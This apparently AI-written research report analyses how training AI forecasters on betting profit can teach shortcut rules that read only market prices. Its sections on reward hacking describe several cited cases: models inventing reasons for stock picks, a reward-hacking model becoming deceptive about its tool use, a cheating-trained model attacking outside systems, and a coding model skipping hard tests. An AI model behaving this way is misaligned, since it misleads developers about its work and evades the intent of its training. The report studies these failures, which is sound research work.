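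These bets can make money from a finished forecast, but their profit would be a poor training reward. With Brier-sized bets, the expected profit is 2(p − q)(π − q), which keeps rising as the forecast moves further from the price in the right direction. In the example, an accurate forecast of 38% earns 0.08 cents, while a forecast of 0% earns twenty times as much because the bet is twenty times as large. A model trained on this profit would learn to push every forecast towards 0% or 100%.

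### What 18 models earned

Gu and colleagues applied their split to 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI models made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They simulated bets at the recorded buying and selling prices and assumed the bets did not move those prices, so the results exclude the liquidity loss. The table shows some results for Brier-sized bets, as a percentage of the money spent. The letters stand for different prompts given to the same model.

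| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9 | 27.4 to 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0 | 16.7 to 42.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8 | 2.3 to 33.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | 22.9 | +7.3 | −3.3 to 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −23.8 | 23.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 to 4.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8 | −13.2 to −0.1 |

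Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, forecast better than the market and made money. GPT-5.5 (B), from OpenAI, forecast worse than the market and still made money, because its forecasts were much further from the prices.

The same figures suggest that GPT-5.5 (B) disagreed with the market in useful directions but by far too much. If every forecast moves part of the way back towards the price, the profit on the resulting bets shrinks in proportion to the remaining disagreement, but the divergence shrinks with its square. For GPT-5.5 (B), keeping about a quarter of each disagreement would change the score gap from −15.4 to about +2. For Claude Fable 5, the best share to keep is 87%, which would hardly change its score. These shares were chosen using the same data they are evaluated on, so the gains are somewhat overstated.

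GPT-5.5 (B)'s profit may also be partly luck. Of the 18 models, 13 had negative score gaps, and only GPT-5.5 (B) among them had a return clearly above zero. The other two GPT-5.5 variants in the table had no clear profit. The theorem proves that an inaccurate forecaster can profit, but this test provides only one weak example.

Flat bets, which stake the same amount on every market, were much worse at separating the two models. Claude Fable 5 would have earned about 2% with them, and GPT-5.5 (B) about 4%. A developer who trained on flat-bet profit would have had no reason to prefer the more accurate forecaster.

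Kelly stakes did even worse in this test and wiped out many of the models' bankrolls, including Claude Fable 5's. Gu and colleagues blame overconfident forecasts, which lead to oversized bets. Their formula may also have contributed because, as printed, it divides the disagreement by 1 − q for both Yes and No bets, when it should divide by q for No bets. If Yes is expensive, the printed formula can produce a No bet larger than the whole bankroll, which can't happen with the correct formula.

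A separate simulation compared four artificial forecasters that had identical Brier scores but disagreed with the market in different ways. When all four scored worse than the market by the same amount, their losses on Brier-sized bets ranged from 30% to 77%. Profit therefore depends heavily on where a forecaster's errors occur, even when the average error is the same.

Gu and colleagues also tried their method with real money. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. It updated its forecasts every two hours and filled 236 orders in 129 markets. It ended with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees, an 80% return. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

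Much of the profit came from a few good bets. One contract was on whether the US oil reserve would be above 415 million barrels on 1 April. The government had announced large withdrawals, and the agent at first bet that the level would fall below the line. It then worked out that the official report gave the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Fridays, before the first withdrawals would show up. It switched sides, bought 81 Yes shares at 12 cents, and sold them the next day at 87 cents. After subtracting its earlier losses on the contract, it made $45.65, or 28% of the pilot's profit.

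That bet is a clear case of an information edge. The researchers attribute 72 of the 80 percentage points to the score gap and 8 to divergence. However, the agent often sold before the outcome was known, so part of its success came from anticipating price changes. The pilot shows that these bets can remain profitable after real spreads and fees, but it is too short and too dependent on a few trades to show what return to expect.

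### Errors that differ from the market's

*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (Hubáček and Šír, 2020) argues that a forecaster can profit while being less accurate than the market. A market maker has to quote a price on every contract, but a taker can choose which side to buy, so the taker only needs to know whether the price is too high or too low. With flat bets, the taker has an expected loss only when the price lies between the true chance and the forecast. If all three numbers were independent random draws, that would happen a third of the time.

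What matters is how the forecaster's errors relate to the market's. Suppose the true chance is always 50%, and the price is 30 cents half the time and 70 cents the other half. The forecaster always says either 20% or 80%, so it is always further from the truth than the market. Three cases are possible:

- If the forecaster errs in the same direction as the market, it says 20% when the price is 30 cents. It buys No for 70 cents when No is worth 50, and it loses 20 cents every time.
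- If its errors are unrelated to the market's, it picks the right side half the time and breaks even.
- If it errs in the opposite direction, it says 80% when the price is 30 cents. It buys Yes for 30 cents when Yes is worth 50, and it gains 20 cents every time.

The forecaster's accuracy is the same in all three cases. Hubáček and Šír use the term "decorrelation" for making a model's errors less like the market's. They prove that a model whose errors are perfectly opposed to the market's earns the maximum possible profit from flat bets, provided that both the price and the forecasts are right on average at every level of the true chance.

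The log-wealth reward scores such a model differently. In one of their examples, the true chance is 50%, the price is 30 cents and the forecast is 70%. A flat bet on Yes returns 67% on average, but full Kelly stakes produce no growth because the forecast and the price are both off by 20 points. Half-Kelly stakes grow the bankroll by about 9% per bet, because they match the full Kelly stakes for a forecast halfway between 30% and 70%, which here equals the true chance.

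Fabian Wunderlich and Daniel Memmert reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 article on whether betting returns are a useful measure of accuracy. Wunderlich (2022) explains in *Sports forecasting* that they simulated bettors and bookmakers whose forecasts were equally accurate. The bettors made money in almost every case, and they made more when their errors had less in common with the bookmakers'. Wunderlich and Memmert also describe a "profitability paradox", in which each of two models can profit by betting against prices set by the other, so profit can't show which model is more accurate. If the true chance is 50%, for example, a model that says 70% profits by buying at 30 cents, and a model that says 30% profits by selling at 70 cents.

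In their simulation, a more accurate bettor still earned more when everything else was held constant. But they object to inferring that a model is accurate because it made a profit.

Calling such a model "bad" is slightly misleading, though, because a lasting profit always means that its bets contain something the price lacks, even if its stated probabilities are poor. The model may have an information edge, or it may just be exploiting a pricing error. If its one-share bets earn an average profit of g dollars, moving each price by g in the direction of the model's bet produces a forecast that beats the market's Brier score by g². For the price-only rule at the start of the report, g is 2 cents and the improvement is 0.0004, which is exactly the rule's score gap.

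### A test on basketball

Hubáček and Šír tested decorrelation on 9,093 professional basketball games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons. They trained a neural network on basic player statistics and compared its forecasts with bookmakers' odds. Instead of minimising only the squared error, they also rewarded the network for disagreeing with the bookmaker:

loss = (p − y)² − γ(p − q)²

In this loss, q is the probability implied by the bookmaker's odds, and γ sets how much the disagreement counts. In terms of the split of Gu and colleagues, the loss equals −(score gap + γ × divergence), apart from a term the model can't affect. Setting γ to 0 trains the network for accuracy alone, and setting it to 1 trains it for the profit of Brier-sized bets.

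The table shows results for networks that did not receive the odds as an input. The last column uses stakes chosen to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is expected profit divided by its standard deviation.

| γ | Winners picked correctly | Profit with flat bets | Profit with Sharpe-ratio stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
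| 1 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

The bookmakers picked about 69% of winners, more than any version of the network. Some decorrelation improved the results under both betting methods, but training purely for profit, with γ at 1, gave the worst accuracy and lost money under both. The formula for Brier-sized profit suggests that this is because nothing at that setting keeps the forecasts from going to 0% or 100%, so the network can become extremely confident based on noise.

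The evidence for actual profits is thin. Flat bets, the theory's main focus, lost money at every setting, although the bookmakers' margins of 2.5% to 4.5% explain some of the loss. The reported errors for the gains with Sharpe-ratio stakes are small, such as 0.14 points for the 1.7% profit, but they only reflect differences between ten training runs on the same games and leave out luck in the games themselves. Even 9,093 equal bets at even odds would have a standard error of about 1%, so a gain of 1.7% could be chance.

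Wunderlich and Memmert measured this kind of luck by placing bets at random on real odds. In women's tennis, more than 5% of the random strategies returned at least 10% over 100 bets, and more than 5% returned at least 15% over 50 bets. Wunderlich recommends that anyone who reports a betting return also report how likely random betting was to produce it.

The decorrelation argument also assumes that prices have no systematic bias. Hubáček and Šír checked this for their basketball odds and found no bias large enough to trade on. They acknowledge that decorrelation can reduce profits when the market is more biased than the model, and note that a bettor could exploit such a market by trading every contract in the mispriced range. Kalshi's cheap contracts are systematically mispriced, at least before trading costs. A model can learn from the price alone which way these contracts are mispriced,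 and none of the three rewards in this section would stop it from profiting from that.

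## How training can settle on a rule that reads only the price

A profit reward lets a model earn money from a pricing error without knowing anything about events, but it doesn't follow that training will lead the model there. The argument that it will has five premises:

1. Prices in the training data are systematically wrong.
2. The model sees the price.
3. A price-only rule is easy to find.
4. Knowledge of events adds little to the reward beyond what the rule earns.
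5. Training ends before the model develops deeper skill.

If all five premises hold, training will probably produce a model that bets against cheap contracts and writes a plausible analysis for each bet. But every premise is open to a serious objection, and the developer controls whether some of the premises hold.

### Whether the prices are wrong and the model sees them

Pricing errors vary with subject, price and time. Qiu and Qiu found that most low and middle prices in Polymarket's weather markets were close to how often the events happened. For a model trained on many kinds of market, there may therefore be no single rule that is profitable in all of them. The model could learn a more specific rule, such as betting against cheap political contracts more than two days before the outcome. That would still be a narrow exploit, but each added condition leaves less data to learn from. If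 a quarter of 2,000 training questions have cheap contracts and the rule differs across seven subjects, each version has only about 70 examples.

Trading costs can also erase the profit from the mispricing. On Kalshi's figures, a taker who buys No at 95 cents keeps about a quarter of a cent on average after fees. But costs discourage the rule only if the developer includes them in the reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues added 1 cent to the price of every trade in their betting simulation. A reward that uses the last traded price and ignores trading costs would credit the model with profits that no trader could collect.

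The developer also decides whether the model sees the price. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues gave their model the question and some news headlines but not the price, so it couldn't apply a rule based on the price. Hiding the price deprives the model of useful information, because the price was a better forecast than any model in that study. It may also fail, because a model that can search the web may find the odds in a news story. Under the one-share reward, the model doesn't need the exact price, because if it forecasts 0% for anything that sounds unlikely, it will buy No on most cheap contracts.

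### Which habit stands out from the noise

Suppose a model could learn either of two strategies. The first is to buy No at 95 cents on longshots that win 2% of the time. This gains 5 cents on 98 bets out of 100 and loses 95 cents on the other two, for an average profit of 3 cents a bet and a standard deviation of 14 cents. The second is to research 50-cent contracts well enough to pick the winning side 52% of the time. This earns an average of 2 cents a bet, with a standard deviation of 50 cents.

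The average profit equals its standard error after (standard deviation ÷ average profit)² bets. That is about 22 bets for the longshot habit and 625 for the research, so it takes about 29 times as many bets to distinguish the research's profit from chance. After 100 bets, the chance of a net loss is less than 2% for the longshot habit and about 31% for the research.

GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it pushes towards an answer in proportion to how far the reward exceeds the group's average. The average push towards each habit therefore depends on its average profit, which is only 1.5 times as large for the longshot habit. The random variation around that average differs much more. After 100 bets of each kind, the pushes add up to 300 cents, give or take 140, for the longshot habit and 200 cents, give or take 500, for research. Training could therefore easily have weakened the better-informed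 habit by chance.

This noise slows the learning of the research habit, but it averages out over enough questions. Training would then teach both habits, so the argument depends heavily on training being short.

The 29-fold gap also depends on the numbers chosen. The table repeats the calculation with figures from real markets, all before trading costs.

| Habit | Average profit | Standard deviation | Bets until profit equals its standard error |
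|---|---|---|---|
| Buy No at 95 cents, illustration | 3 cents | 14 cents | 22 |
| Buy No at 95 cents, with the error measured on Kalshi | 1.6 cents | 18 cents | 128 |
| Buy No on the average Polymarket longshot | 0.23 cents | 10 cents | 1,760 |
| Research at 50 cents, illustration | 2 cents | 50 cents | 625 |
| Research at about 50 cents, with the edge of Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' best model | 11.8 cents | 49 cents | 17 |

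The longshot habit still stands out about five times faster than the modest research on Kalshi's figures, but more slowly on Polymarket's. The last row is the best evidence that information can earn more than exploiting the bias. The best model's bets on contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents won 11.8 percentage points more often than the price implied (95% interval: 8.0 to 15.7), and these contracts produced almost all of its profit. Pricing errors in the middle of the range could explain some of that edge, but an edge of this size would be at least as easy to learn as the longshot habit.

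The extra profit from research can also become noticeable after relatively few cheap contracts. In the example at the start of the report, the informed forecaster earns 3.2 cents more per contract than the price-only rule because it buys Yes on the 100 contracts to which it gives a 21% chance. The average extra profit equals its standard error after about 74 contracts, compared with 73 for the rule's own 2-cent profit. However, training can only strengthen answers that the model already produces some of the time, and if the model never does the research, none of its answers earn the extra 3.2 cents.

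Fees make modest research harder to learn, because Kalshi's taker fee is highest at 50 cents. At that price, the fee takes 1.75 cents of the 2-cent research profit, compared with a third of a cent of the 3-cent longshot profit. It would then take 40,000 bets to distinguish the remaining research profit from luck.

### How scaling the reward changes the lesson

These calculations use raw profits, but standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), this makes training more stable. Betting profits are noisy, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that the division helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together.

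*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation discards the size of a win or loss in a group of two answers. With one-share bets, it does so in a group of any size. On a 5-cent contract, if the event doesn't happen, the No buyers gain 5 cents and the Yes buyers lose 5. If it does, the No buyers lose 95 cents and the Yes buyers gain 95. The division puts both cases on the same scale, so a rare loss of 95 cents counts no more than a common gain of 5.

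The reward then no longer measures profit. In a group with one buyer on each side, buying No on the 5-cent longshot gets +1 in 98% of cases and −1 in the other 2%, for an average of 0.96. If the longshot were instead too cheap, with a true chance of 10%, buying No would lose 5 cents a bet on average but still score 0.80. The research habit would score just 0.04. Training would teach the model to back the likelier outcome at any price, which makes money only where longshots are overpriced.

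The same division distorts training on accuracy. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained with the Brier score, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used simulated events whose true probabilities they knew. Their model's forecasts were well calibrated without the division, but with it the model ended up forecasting either 1% or 99%, the most extreme answers available.

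Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out what the division makes the model aim for. In a large group, training replaces the true probability of each outcome with that probability divided by the spread of the group's scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a yes-or-no event and a group of similar forecasts, their formula simplifies under both the Brier and log scores to:

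target odds = true odds × current odds

If the true chance is 5% and the model already forecasts 5%, both odds are 1 to 19, so the target odds are 1 to 361, or about 0.3%. Training pushes an accurate model away from the right answer, and each step lowers the next target.

Scoring profit per dollar staked instead of per share changes how strongly training reinforces each habit. It does not change the number of bets needed to tell each habit's profit from luck, because it multiplies a bet's average profit and standard deviation by the same amount. With one share per bet, choosing No over Yes is worth 6 cents on the 5-cent contract, and choosing the researched side is worth 4 cents on the 50-cent contract. With a dollar per bet, these become 63 cents and 8 cents. A dollar bet on Yes at 5 cents also earns 19 dollars if it wins, as much as the average advantage from more than 200 research bets.

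The log-wealth reward avoids these problems of scale if the developer leaves out the division. With full Kelly stakes, the reward is the forecast's log score minus the price's log score, and the price is the same for every answer in the group. Subtracting the group average therefore cancels the price's score, and the update is the same as in training on the log score. The price can then influence the model only as evidence in the prompt.

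### Why the simplest rule may come first

Shortcut learning means relying on a pattern that works in the training data but doesn't match the intended task. *DynaCF* (2026) credits this description to a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe two well-known early examples in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, and a game-playing agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right because the coin was always there.

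Training can favour a price-only rule because the price is a single number in the prompt and the same rule applies to elections, football and the weather. Every cheap contract therefore reinforces it, whereas knowledge about elections mostly helps with elections. In experiments, networks also tend to rely on features that are easy to learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small networks to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually influenced later choices more than colour. Features the networks learned early persisted and weakened the learning of new features that appeared alongside them.

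Language models learn shortcuts too. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from running code. They added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index entry to the factual questions. When they later put the tag on school arithmetic problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. The tag barely affected its accuracy, so a developer who checked only the answers could have missed the extra searches.

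However, the agent learned the shortcut only for a tool it had learned to use well. Its factual accuracy rose during training while its maths accuracy stayed flat, and tags linked to the code tool had little effect. A model may likewise need some skill at betting before it learns a rule about prices. The comparison is imperfect because the price, unlike the useless tag, predicts profit in a biased market, so training is more likely to produce a rule that uses it.

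The most serious objection to the idea that a model learns the price rule first is that it already knows a great deal about events and normally reasons about them when asked for a forecast. Even the untrained model in Turtel, Franklin and colleagues' simulation made a profit. But a model could also have picked up the shortcut in pretraining, since the favourite-longshot bias has been in the literature since 1949. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can activate memorised material instead of improving reasoning. Whether the model first learns to apply the price rule or to research events probably depends on which it already tries more often.

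### Whether training ends too soon

Forecasting datasets are small by the standards of these calculations. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, using each one once. Even if every question suited the 2-cent research habit, its average profit would be less than two standard errors above zero. If only a quarter of the questions had cheap contracts, the average profit from the 3-cent longshot habit would be almost five standard errors above zero. Repeating the questions doesn't easily solve this, because the model starts to memorise the outcomes.

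Once the rule is in place, it can also slow further learning. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that buys No on cheap contracts 99% of the time will include a Yes in only about 8% of groups of eight answers. In the other 92%, all eight answers get the same reward, regardless of how careful their analysis was.

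Still, short training can teach more than a simple rule. Ye and colleagues trained a model to search for news and forecast from it, scoring its forecasts with the Brier score on only 1,028 events, most of them at several dates before the outcome. To test whether training had improved its searches, they gave articles found by the trained and untrained models to four other models that had no search tools. All four forecast better with the trained model's articles, with Brier scores 0.011 to 0.016 lower. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, scored 0.612 with them and 0.623 with the untrained model's articles.

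That is good evidence that outcome training can improve research. The larger gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, which improved the Brier score by about 0.06 with the same articles. The Brier score also gives the model more to learn from than one-share profit does, because it distinguishes between forecasts on the same side of the price. The result shows that a model can develop deeper skill from a small training set, but not that a profit reward would produce that skill.

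### What kind of failure this is

Whether a price-only rule is a failure depends on what the developer wanted. If the aim was to make money and the rule keeps earning after real costs, the model does what the developer wanted.

If the developer wanted accurate forecasts, choosing one-share profit as the reward was a mistake, because a forecast of 0% can earn as much as an accurate one.

Reward hacking is a closely related description. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines it as exploiting a flaw in the reward function to get the reward without learning the intended behaviour. The price-only rule fits this definition if the developer used profit as a stand-in for knowledge of events. The clearest case is training in a simulator that ignores spreads, because the profit doesn't exist outside the simulator. The model doesn't have to know that it is exploiting a flaw.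 Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about its reward.

Goal misgeneralization is when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse looking for cheese in mazes that usually have it in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner does well until someone moves the cheese. The researchers prove that if mazes with the cheese elsewhere are rare enough in training, a policy of always going to the corner can come within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how likely it is.

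This description fits if the reward was right for the training market and the developer wanted a model that would find good bets in any market. On the thousand contracts at the start of the report, the price-only rule and the informed forecaster bet differently on only one contract in ten. Training can't rule out the price-only rule unless it can detect a difference of 3.2 cents per contract. But a fixed habit of buying No on contracts priced below 10 cents is hardly a goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish between learning the wrong goal and learning a shortcut policy, and the habit is closer to a shortcut policy. A model that searched new exchanges for cheap contracts to bet against would be a better example of the wrong goal.

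The rule is overfitting if the pricing error appeared in the training questions only by chance. Buying No on 100 fairly priced 5-cent contracts makes money about 44% of the time, and it earns at least 3 cents a bet about 12% of the time. A model could learn the same rule from this luck as from a real bias, but the profit would disappear on new questions from the same market. When Levy trained models on arithmetic problems with coin-flip outcomes, the results depended on the flips. In one run, the model's results were closer to those of a model trained on the true answers than to those of one rewarded only for formatting, but the reverse was true in another run with different flips.

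### A stock-picking model trained on returns

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the closest real experiment in *Trade-R1*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose Chinese stocks from news and market summaries. The reward was how far its portfolio beat the market index over the next ten days, minus trading costs. The training data covered July 2024 to June 2025, and they tested the model on the following four months.

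On Chinese stocks, the trained model returned 37.6% and the untrained one 32.6%. On US stocks, which it had not trained on, the trained model returned 12.6% and the untrained one 16.9%. The rate of made-up claims in its reasoning on the Chinese test, as judged by another AI model, rose from 2% to 23%. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking and argue that the model had memorised stocks that did well in the training period and was inventing reasons to buy them.

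The evidence for worse reasoning is much stronger than the evidence for worse returns. The untrained model's US return had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across five runs, about the size of the drop after training. Sun and colleagues also trained two versions with an added reward for reasoning that matched the evidence. These versions reasoned far more accurately about Chinese stocks but returned only 11.4% and 15.3% on US stocks, also below the untrained model, so invented reasons can't fully explain the poor US results.

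The model stayed profitable in China after the training period, so it probably did more than overfit to a few lucky months. But it lost its advantage in another country, so it seems to have learned a shortcut that depends on the Chinese market.

### Whether a narrow exploit spreads

Learning to exploit a reward can affect behaviour on other tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained to hack its rewards became more deceptive about its tool use during training, while a comparison model became less deceptive. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model in 80 reinforcement learning environments where it could cheat. The model later attacked outside computer systems in simulated tests, although it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader to satisfy.

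Results with open models are less consistent. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got several models to cheat reliably on programming tasks. In a test of willingness to frame a colleague, the rate of bad behaviour reached 71% in one run but was 0% in another. One of the larger models became less misaligned overall in one setting.

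None of these experiments involved betting, and their results probably transfer poorly to a price-only rule. Tampering with a programming test breaks the obvious intent of the task, but a sensible human trader might also buy No on an overpriced contract, so the bet itself gives a model little reason to become deceptive elsewhere. The risk is greater if the developer asks for forecasts based on research and the model learns to write analyses that have nothing to do with its bets. Made-up claims jumped in the stock-picking experiment, which suggests that a profit reward can cause this, although those claims were part of the trained task and did not spread to a new one.

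## What models have done when trained on outcomes or set to bet

A forecaster may be able to bet profitably even if its training never rewarded profit. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues tested this with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its reward in training was the negative Brier score, with deductions for gibberish or a missing explanation. They then calculated what the trained model's forecasts would have earned as bets.

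The best version in their November 2025 journal article trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. For each of the 1,265 Polymarket questions in the test, it combined seven forecasts, all dated after the last training question had resolved. The team also used OpenAI's o3 to find and remove questions whose headlines gave away later information.

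In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. ReMax is a training algorithm that, like the modified GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Simulated profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 | positive |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | $39 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 | $52 |
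| Trained with GRPO, without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 | $54 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 | none |

Training clearly improved the forecasts, though they stayed far less accurate than the market price. In the simulation, the ReMax model bought one share on every question and made $52 on $433 of purchases, a 12% return. If the bets were independent, that profit is about three standard errors above zero, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it.

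Turtel and colleagues did not compare this return with that of a rule based only on price. The model paid an average of 34 cents a share and won about 38% of its bets, so it mostly bought the cheaper side. The right comparison would therefore be a rule that always buys the cheaper side. A forecaster with limited information tends to stay near 50%, so its forecasts fall above low prices and below high ones. A model that answered 50% to every question would buy the cheaper side every time, and the study doesn't report what that would have earned.

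The favourite-longshot bias is an unlikely source of the profit, because it hurts people who buy cheap contracts. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's much larger Polymarket sample, even contracts at 35 to 40 cents were overpriced. Unless the test questions were unusual, buying the cheaper side would have lost money, and the model probably learned something from the headlines that the price didn't reflect. But the untrained model and o1 also made money, as one would expect if underdogs happened to do well in this sample. Deciding between these explanations would require the missing baseline.

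The profit also depends on low trading costs. If each share had cost 5 cents more than the last quoted price, instead of the assumed 1 cent, the extra cost would have been $50.60, nearly the whole profit.

### Training on market moves

Accuracy can also improve while trading results get worse. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling, using prices, volumes and technical indicators. They rewarded the model for correct labels. The trained model classified days much more accurately than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate version returned −14.8%.

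The reward did not depend on how far the price moved. A model that correctly predicts nine rises of 1% and misses one fall of 12% is right 90% of the time and still loses money. Jang and colleagues describe the result as both objective mismatch and reward hacking. Objective mismatch seems the better description, since the model did improve at the task it was given.

In *Towards Smarter Trading*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Li (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen models with GRPO to trade stocks based on price indicators, news and company accounts. In the first 500 steps, the rewards covered formatting, factual grounding and trading rules. In the next 1,000, Li rewarded trading profit directly, giving it 60% of the weight.

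Li measured profit by simulating two accounts for five trading days from the same starting point, one with the model's trade and one with no trade. The reward was based on the difference between them, passed through a tanh function to flatten large gains and losses. The profit reward rose slowly during training, while compliance with the trading rules stayed level. Li tested the models on five stocks from November 2025 to March 2026 and concludes that the method produces coherent, risk-aware strategies.

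If a model's reward compares each trade with doing nothing, and most stocks rise during training, the model can collect rewards by always buying. This is the stock-market equivalent of a price-only rule. *Trading-R1* (2025), an earlier language model for stock trading, prevents this by subtracting the market's return from the stock's. Sun and colleagues did the same in their stock-picking experiment, but their model still learned to invent reasons for its picks.

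In a prediction market, the tanh function would cause a different problem, because training would favour betting against longshots even if their prices were exactly right. If a 5-cent contract is fairly priced, buying No gains 5 cents 95% of the time and loses 95 cents otherwise, for an average profit of zero. If the reward were tanh(profit ÷ 50 cents), the same bet would score about +0.047 on average, because the function halves the large loss and barely changes the small gain. Li's models had to set stop-loss prices, which limit large losses on stocks, but a stop-loss is little help if a contract jumps from 5 cents to a dollar when the news breaks.

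### Prophet Arena and the missing No rule

Most of the evidence on betting comes from models that were never trained to bet. Yang and colleagues built Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news summary and the current Kalshi prices. Their October 2025 results cover 23 models and 1,367 events, three-quarters of them in sports. Each model bet a dollar on every contract, choosing the side with the higher expected return under its own forecast.

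OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187, though both figures have a margin of error of 0.006. Its bets lost money, returning 94.3 cents per dollar. Claude Sonnet 4 got back 90.9 cents, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.3, Grok 4 86.4 and Llama 4 Scout 80.5. The market baseline, which uses the price as its forecast, got back 89.9 cents.

That baseline is odd, because a forecaster that agrees with the price has no reason to prefer either side. As written, the betting rule buys Yes when the forecast equals the price, so the baseline buys Yes on nearly everything. The events averaged more than 50 contracts each, and many of those must have been longshots. A model could therefore beat the baseline just by buying fewer longshots.

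A fairer test would include a rule that always buys the more expensive side. In Bürgi and colleagues' Kalshi data, contracts above 50 cents earned a small positive return before fees. If the same held for these events, the rule would have done better than GPT-5 without using any news. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies cover different periods and use different prices.

GPT-5's small lead in accuracy is open to the same doubt. The market's calibration error was 0.069, so the miscalibration part of its Brier score should be at least the square of that, or about 0.0048. Someone who corrected the prices with hindsight, based on the prices alone, could have improved that score by roughly that much. GPT-5's lead was 0.003. Yang and colleagues average the two measures differently, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but a lead this small doesn't require any knowledge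 of the events.

Several models beat the market price by more when the outcome was further away, while the market was the most accurate in the final hours. The models may have reasoned better from background knowledge. But Le found that Kalshi's sports prices were also most biased far ahead of the outcome, so the models could also have gained their early advantage by correcting the price. Gu and colleagues' July 2026 results showed newer models beating market prices by wider margins.

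### A season of football betting

In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues gave agents decades of match data and had them write their own statistical models and bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. In results from April 2026, each of five AI models bet through the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log-score deficit per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0.016 |
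| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 0.080 |

On the bets they placed, all five agents' forecasts scored worse than the bookmakers' odds, by the amounts in the last column. The agents also had to overcome a bookmaker margin of about 5.3%. With full Kelly stakes, a deficit of 0.016 on each of GPT-5.4's 115 bets would have cut its bankroll by about 84%. GPT-5.4 lost much less because it bet a small share of its bankroll each time. In one run, it found that its model scored worse than the odds, and it then bet a penny on most matchdays.

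Claude Opus 4.6 mostly combined decision-tree models and staked 15% to 25% of the Kelly amount. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct Kelly function but never used it. In one run, after a series of malformed commands, it accidentally bet 98% of its money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

None of the runs that Grady and colleagues describe made its money from the favourite-longshot bias. The agents mostly erred towards longshots instead. In 22 of the 25 runs they systematically misjudged draws and longshots, and several runs lost heavily by backing outsiders. On the opening day, one Claude Opus 4.6 run gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, when the odds implied 12.5%. The agent bet on Burnley, the draw and a low score, and lost all three bets.

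Longshots also produced the best result. GPT-5.4's most successful run turned £220 into about £295, and a single £8.64 bet at decimal odds of 10 (a 10% implied chance) made a profit of £77.76, slightly more than the run's entire profit. If training had reinforced that run, it would have strengthened a tendency to bet on longshots that lost money elsewhere.

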